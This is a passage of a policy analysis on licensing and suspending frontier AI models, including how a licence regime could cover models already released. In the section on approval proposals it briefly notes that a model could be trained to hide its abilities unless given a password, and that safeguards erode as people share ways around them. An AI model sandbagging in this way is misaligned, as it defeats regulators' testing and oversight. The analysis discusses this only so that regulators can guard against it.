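The weakness of an emergency power is that it depends on what the government already knows. A licensing authority can refuse or suspend a license because a company has not supplied evidence, but under section 8 a model stays on sale when evidence is missing. Very large developers would have outside assessors, who would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, and Commerce could demand an extra assessment of these developers at any time. Smaller frontier developers would have no outside assessor and would not need to publish a model report for an unchanged old model. They would have to report serious incidents, usually within 72 hours, but only after the incidents had occurred. The FRONTIER Act would give Commerce no subpoena power, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security that power.

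An emergency order is also poorly suited to a long dispute. To keep a model off the market for a year, the Secretary would need a provisional order, a final order and three renewals, with a new finding each time. A license suspension, by contrast, can last until the company fixes the problem. Frequent renewals are a sensible protection against abuse, particularly after the suspicion that the June order was retaliation, but they also mean that a dangerous model could return to sale because an official missed a deadline or lost interest.

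Some critics will object that a single cabinet member should not be able to switch off a product used by millions, even for 45 days. Expiry dates and the duty to give reasons partly address this objection, but developers still lack early court review. Letting a judge hear an urgent challenge within days, while the model stayed off, would protect developers better with little loss of safety.

The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or disclosure about catastrophic risk. The audit category expressly includes approval requirements meant to reduce catastrophic risk, whether they apply before a model is developed or before it is released. A state therefore probably could not create its own license for frontier models, although the bill creates no federal one.

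### Where the bills stand

Congress has not enacted any of these bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Lieu has since become chair of the House Democratic caucus. He wants Congress to pass shutdown powers before the new members arrive, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Any bill that has not passed by early January expires, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

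Democrats will then control both chambers, and a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their Senate leader, has called AI a top priority. Stanton quotes two academics who disagree about the prospects for regulation. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation that Congress passes, and thinks Congress is unlikely to get enough Republican votes to override a veto. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of inaction and may cooperate.

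## How a frontier AI license could cover models released before it

The main bills of 2026 would not license frontier models, although Bullock says senior Trump administration officials considered an FDA-style license that spring. If Congress creates a license later, many models will already be in use when it takes effect. An invented example shows how the five transition designs would treat them.

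### Five models on the first day

Suppose that an imaginary Model License Act takes effect on January 1. From that day, nobody may offer a frontier model to others, or use one internally, without a license from a new Model Office. Five models are already in use:

- Rowan, a large developer, released its hosted flagship four months ago.
- Rowan also hosts an older model, which it plans to retire on day 240.
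- Rowan's staff use a third model, stronger than the flagship, that the company has never released.
- Hazel posted an open-weight model a year ago, and thousands of people have downloaded it.
- Linden trained Hazel's model further on medical texts and sells access to the result, a derived model.

The Office needs a year to review an application. If the act sets a deadline, companies must apply by day 120. If the act instead lets the Office call for applications, the Office starts with the one for Rowan's flagship, also due by day 120. Under both designs, a model can stay in use while its application is pending, and the Office has no separate emergency power. The table shows whether the Office could suspend the flagship.

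| Design | Day 1 | Day 180 | After review | Who bears the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | No | No | There is no review | The government, under some other law |
| Deemed license | Yes | Yes | Yes | The Office at first; Rowan once the Office demands evidence, if the act allows that |
| Call for applications | No | No, if Rowan applied on time | Yes | Nobody until the call, then Rowan |
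| Application deadline | No | No, if Rowan applied on time | Yes | Rowan, once it has to apply |
| Ban until approved | Use is already unlawful | Use is still unlawful | Yes, if Rowan won a license | Rowan, from day 1 |

Suppose that on day 2 researchers find a reliable way around the flagship's safeguards. With a deemed license, the Office can suspend the model the same day. Under a ban the model is already off, but so are the other four models, which have no known problems. Under the other three designs the Office has to wait or rely on another law. If Rowan applies on day 120 and the review takes a year, the wait lasts until day 485, almost 16 months after the act took effect.

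If the act also let the Office demand test results, as Britain's medicines law did, Rowan might have to produce them by day 180 or risk losing its deemed license.

Rowan's older model would go unreviewed under both application designs, because Rowan will retire it on day 240. Under a ban, Rowan would probably retire it on day 1 instead of paying for an application. Under an exemption, Rowan might keep it running longer than planned to put off the cost of licensing a replacement, as owners of coal boilers did.

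The internal model is the easiest one for the Office to miss. A deemed license arises automatically, so the Office could have the power to suspend a model it had never heard of. The act could require companies to list their models to claim the license, as British drug companies had to. An exemption would need to be limited to the model's current use, or Rowan could release the model to the public in March without any review. *Certified Safe* treats secret internal use as one of the hardest violations to prevent, because the temptation grows with the model's value, and recommends protecting employees who report it.

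Hazel gives its model away, so it may see no reason to apply for a license. Under the deadline design, its posting of the model becomes unlawful on day 121, but the people who downloaded the model still have it. Thousands of small users would need a license if the act required one from everyone who runs a model, but all of them could carry on after Hazel lost its license if the act required one only from Hazel. A workable compromise would require licenses from Hazel and the large companies that host its model for paying customers.

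Linden's model could share Hazel's license or have its own. If it shares Hazel's, suspending that license stops both models, even if Linden has made its version safer. If it has its own, the Office must act against each derived model separately. The act also has to cover derived models that companies build after January 1. If these could share an exemption, the exemption would keep growing, as the one for medical devices did.

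### What a suspension can stop

The Model Office would deal with far fewer sellers than Britain's medicines regulator did. *Certified Safe* expects few models to need approval, because training one costs so much. Derived models are much more numerous, and each may cost very little to make. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) lists several kinds, including existing models that someone has trained further and models trained on another model's outputs.

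Stopping a hosted model is easier than recalling a drug because the provider can switch it off for everyone within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable. The provider can often also stop derived models on its own platform. OpenAI, for example, shuts down customers' fine-tuned versions of a model along with the original.

But a hosted model may run on several companies' platforms. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Anthropic retired Claude Haiku 3 from its own platforms on April 20, 2026, but partners that host its models set their own retirement dates. Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* lists the same model's scheduled shutdown as August 23, four months later. A suspension order addressed only to the developer could therefore leave the model running on partners' platforms.

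| Model | Who needs to receive the order | What could continue anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted flagship | Rowan and every partner that hosts it | Little, apart from models already trained on its answers |
| Older hosted model | The same companies | The same, plus any private access that Rowan still sells after retirement |
| Open-weight model | Hazel, download sites and commercial hosts | Use of private copies |
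| Internal model | Rowan | Secret use |
| Derived model | Linden and any company that hosts it | Other derived models that the Office has not found |

The main gap in a license's coverage would be copies that people have already downloaded. Each gallon of Elixir Sulfanilamide that inspectors seized was gone for good, but anyone with a copy of a model can make another in minutes. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on how outsiders could check frontier AI developers, accepts that the analogy with product recalls fails for "weights that cannot be recalled".

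An order could still require the best-known download sites to remove Hazel's model and cloud companies to stop selling access to it, which would put off casual users and most businesses. It would do little against a criminal who already has a copy. Hazel's own terms of use may not help either, because they may not restrict what users do with the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found such restrictions in only about a fifth of the models it counted.

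Legislators have so far avoided the problem. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and its derivatives, but only those they still controlled. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of AI laws by the think tank CSIS, finds that even this requirement had little support and that newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan left it out.

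### Model lifetimes and review times

A slow review may end after the model has left the market. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) examined a census of 22 model retirements at three providers. The median model lasted 16.45 months, or about 501 days, and 17 of the 22 lasted less than two years. The FDA took an average of 507 days to review a tobacco product. At that pace, a review that began on the day of a model's release would end about when the typical model in the census retired, and a review of a model already in use would start and end later.

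The table gives recent examples from Anthropic's and OpenAI's records. The start dates come from the models' official names and can differ from the public release dates by a few days.

| Model | Version date | Retirement | Approximate life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | March 7, 2024 | April 20, 2026 | 25 months |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | June 20, 2024 | October 28, 2025 | 16 months |
| GPT-4o | August 6, 2024 | January 14, 2027 (planned) | 29 months |
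| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 months |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 (planned) | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 months |

The census probably understates how long models last, since it leaves out most of those still in service. But companies replace their best models much sooner than they retire them. endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, a volunteer-maintained list, dates GPT-6.1 Sol to September 29, 2026 and GPT-6.2 Sol to November 17, seven weeks later. If every version needed a separate year-long review, the Office would always be several versions behind.

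Academic journals already have a similar problem. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) found 172 papers that cited Claude Sonnet 3.5, and a third of them came out after Anthropic retired the model.

Government paperwork could delay the start of a review for much of a model's lifetime. In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis of how the government could restrict dangerous AI, Mark and Scher (2025) estimate that a US agency may need up to 208 days to clear a new request for information from companies, which is more than 40 percent of the median model lifetime in the census. They want Congress to exempt an AI licensing agency from this process and from the usual public comment on new rules. The paperwork exemption seems sensible for an urgent review. An exemption from public comment would have saved the FDA from two court defeats over e-cigarettes,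 but it would also remove a useful check on an agency that can shut down a product.

A late review can still be useful, because its findings may apply to a newer model that the developer built from the same training run, and because the old model may come back. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models and hopes to make those models publicly available again. OpenAI may sell some developers continued access to a model after its official shutdown. The act should therefore let a company skip the review of a model that will soon be retired only if the retirement is binding, and should require a license before the model returns.

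Short lifetimes also weaken the argument that customers rely on existing models. Anthropic promises customers only 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI normally promises at least six months for its main models, but reserves the right to give less notice for safety or legal reasons. Customers who accept these terms know that the company can retire a model.

Notice still matters to developers whose software relies on a retired model. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied thousands of code changes that moved software off retired models and estimated that 82 percent came after the shutdown date. The share was 89 percent for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, but 13 percent for an OpenAI service that had a year's notice. Some of the late moves involved software nobody was using. Others followed real failures, including an app for identifying dog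 breeds that began to answer "Golden Retriever" every time.

Moving to another model can also change results. Ku and Siddiqui compared a Llama model's answers with those of the replacement its host recommended, using 50 approve-or-refuse cases. The decision changed in 19 of them, although different settings may explain part of this. A few months' notice would spare customers a good deal of trouble when a suspension is not urgent, but in an emergency they would have to accept the disruption.

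### What US law allows

A law is retroactive if it attaches new legal consequences to conduct that came before it, as *Retroactivity of Legislation (Update)* explains. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). In 1991 Congress gave victims of job discrimination a new right to damages. The Court refused to apply that right to earlier discrimination because Congress had not clearly asked for that. It added that a law is not retroactive just because it upsets people's expectations, and that courts can generally apply a new law when they issue orders about future conduct.

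A rule against operating an unlicensed model after January 1 therefore applies to future conduct, even if the developer trained and released the model years earlier. Rowan would break the rule by continuing to serve customers, and each day of service is a new act.

Punishing Rowan for the original release would be different, because the Constitution forbids *ex post facto* laws, which punish people for acts that were legal at the time. The Heritage Foundation's *State Bill of Attainder and State Ex Post Facto* credits a 1798 case with the view that this ban covers only criminal laws, while other clauses limit retroactive civil laws. The limits on civil laws are looser. In *General Motors Corporation v. Romein* (1992), the Supreme Court upheld a Michigan law that made employers repay benefits they had withheld from injured workers, because the law was a rational way to correct the effects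 of a court decision. But a court may strike down a civil law that imposes a severe, disproportionate and extremely retroactive burden, according to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service report. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a law as it applied to a company that Congress had ordered to pay for retired miners' health care, decades after the company left the coal business.

The distinction matters most for Hazel. The Office could order it to stop posting its model as of January 1. Requiring Hazel to pay for harm done with copies people downloaded earlier, or to trace everyone who has one, would add new duties to something it finished a year ago. Congress would have to make that intention clear, and a court might still find the burden too heavy.

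#### Compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Mark and Scher warn that a developer might claim compensation for money it had invested in a model, but they leave the question for others. Under the Supreme Court's main test, from *Penn Central* (1978), courts consider the owner's financial loss, the expectations behind the investment, and the character of the government's action. The Court remarked in *Lucas* (1992) that owners of commercial goods, unlike landowners, should be aware that new regulation might make their property worthless.

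Rowan would probably lose such a claim over a suspension, because it would keep its weights and could sell the model again after fixing the problem. It would have a much stronger claim if the government made it hand over the weights. Its claim over an order to delete them would be somewhere between the two, but the Office would seldom need that order for a hosted model, since it can have the model switched off.

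The wording of the transition rules can affect what companies are entitled to expect. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned trade secrets that a pesticide maker had submitted to EPA to get its licenses. The Supreme Court held that disclosing them could be a taking only if the company had submitted them while the law promised secrecy. By the same logic, owners of existing models would have a better case for compensation if Congress withdrew a permanent exemption than if it withdrew a license that the law had described as temporary.

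Congress can choose to pay compensation even if the Constitution does not require it. If it does, it should not make the Office cover the cost from its own budget, as it made EPA do with pesticides.

#### Hearings

A company that holds a license generally has a right to be heard before losing it. Mark and Scher base this on *Bell v. Burson* (1971). Georgia suspended the licenses of uninsured drivers involved in accidents unless they put up money to cover possible claims, and the Supreme Court held that the state first had to consider whether the driver was likely to be at fault. Courts decide how much procedure is due by weighing the importance of the company's interest, the risk of a mistake, and the burden of more procedure on the government.

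The government can act first and hold the hearing afterward if waiting would be dangerous. In 1908 the Court let Chicago seize spoiled food on this basis, and Mark and Scher expect judges to treat an imminently dangerous AI model the same way. In 1979 the Court also let Massachusetts suspend the license of a driver who refused an alcohol test before holding any hearing. That case is a promising precedent for suspending a model whose developer refuses to let the Office test it, although an AI company would lose far more from a suspension than a driver does. Either way, the hearing should follow quickly.

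A deemed license therefore exposes Rowan to suspension but also gives it some protection. How long the protection lasts depends on the act. Mark and Scher point to a university lecturer who had no right to a hearing when his one-year contract ended, because he had no claim to a second year. They suggest licenses that lapse unless renewed. If the deemed licenses in the example expired after a year, Rowan would have to apply for an ordinary license to continue, and the Office would not have to prove a case against it. The Office would need enough staff to decide applications on time, which Britain's regulator lacked when its licenses of right first came up for renewal.

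#### Free speech

A license normally requires the applicant to justify approval, but Mark and Scher raise a problem that could shift that burden to the government. If the First Amendment protects a model as speech, requiring a license to release it is a prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking. Courts accept some prior restraints, but Mark and Scher conclude that the law would then need clear standards, quick decisions and access to the courts, and that the government would have to justify each refusal.

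They think courts will probably protect the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. The Supreme Court has not ruled on either. Even if the government did have to justify a refusal, it might do so by showing that the developer had not run a required test, which would be much easier than showing that the model was dangerous.

### What writers on AI approval propose

Most research on licensing AI models concerns unreleased models. Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?*, an early assessment of the idea, raised the basic problem that a regulator has little basis for approving anything if it cannot trust a developer's test results. *Certified Safe* takes up the same problem. It is at least as serious for an existing model, because no regulator watched the developer train it.

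*Certified Safe* sets out the most detailed process, which it bases largely on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft:

1. Before training a model above a certain size, the developer predicts what the model will be able to do, describes its security, and gets permission to start.
2. During training, the regulator checks the model against those predictions and draws up a list of safety requirements. The developer plans a test for each one.
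3. After training, the developer runs the tests. The regulator gets full access to the model and repeats a sample of them.
4. If the model passes, the regulator specifies how the developer may deploy it. Any other deployment is illegal.
5. After release, the developer and the regulator retest the model from time to time. The regulator can inspect the company and suspend or revoke its approval.

An existing model has missed the first two steps. It could join at the third, once the regulator had written requirements for it, but the regulator would know less about the model and would find it harder to tell whether the version it tested was the one customers used. *Certified Safe* warns that a developer could get one model approved and deploy another, or train a model to hide its abilities unless someone enters a password. Both tricks are harder when the regulator watches the training. For Rowan's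 flagship, the Office would have to do more of its own testing and should send some of its tests through the public service without warning.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes a certificate that an authority could withdraw at any time on stated grounds, including an incident or a change in regulators' standards. The second ground would rule out the argument about "new information" that Upjohn made over Panalba. But an authority can only withdraw a certificate it has granted, and a model released before the system began would not have one unless the law gave it a deemed license.

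Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to specify when a developer becomes entitled to a hearing, and favor regulating a model from as early as its planning stage. That advice works for new models, but for an existing one the natural starting point is the date the law takes effect, and lawmakers would have to write that into the statute.

*Who Can Say No?* proposes that developers begin with contracts that let outsiders stop certain decisions. It concedes that a developer could withdraw from such a contract if it stood to lose years of work, and that lasting oversight will need a licensing statute. Contracts could still help during a transition, since a developer could sign one for its existing models long before Congress passed a licensing law.

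### Whether to exempt older, weaker models

The case for exempting older models is mostly practical. Many are less capable than newer models that are free to use, so removing them would barely inconvenience an attacker. Developers will retire most hosted ones within a year or two anyway. They have also been in public use long enough for their more obvious faults to show. Reviewing them would take time the Office could spend on Rowan's flagship or, better still, its internal model.

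A model can become more dangerous after its release, even if nobody changes it. *Certified Safe* calls for retesting partly because new tools can make an old model more effective. One example is software that has a model try many approaches to a problem and keeps the best. Another is an automated biology lab, which could carry out work that a model can only describe. A model that was harmless as a chatbot in 2025 might not be as harmless as part of such a system.

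Safeguards can also fail over time as people share ways around them. Anthropic says that a model no longer receives updates once it is "legacy", the stage before the company schedules its retirement. Anthropic could still put a new filter in front of one, as it did for Fable, but a company has less reason to spend money on a product it is about to drop. Users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards with a little more training, and the developer cannot put them back.

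If many weak models can reproduce an exploit, as Anthropic found with Fable's, suspending any one of them achieves little. This is a good reason for the Office not to suspend a particular old model, but a weaker reason to deny it the power to do so, because nobody can tell in advance which old model will turn out to be unusually good at something dangerous.

The act could exempt older models from most of the paperwork but still allow them to be suspended. Rowan's older model would get a deemed license without an application. Rowan would have to list it, report serious incidents and let the Office test it with current tools. If the model did too well on a dangerous task, the Office could demand a full application. The Office would therefore control when the exemption ended, whereas the owners of old power plants controlled when theirs did.

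Hazel's model is harder to deal with, because new tools can make it more dangerous and a suspension would not affect the copies. Testing it would still be worthwhile. For example, if the Office found that the model could now break into a common type of hospital software, it could warn the hospitals and the software's maker before an attacker found out.
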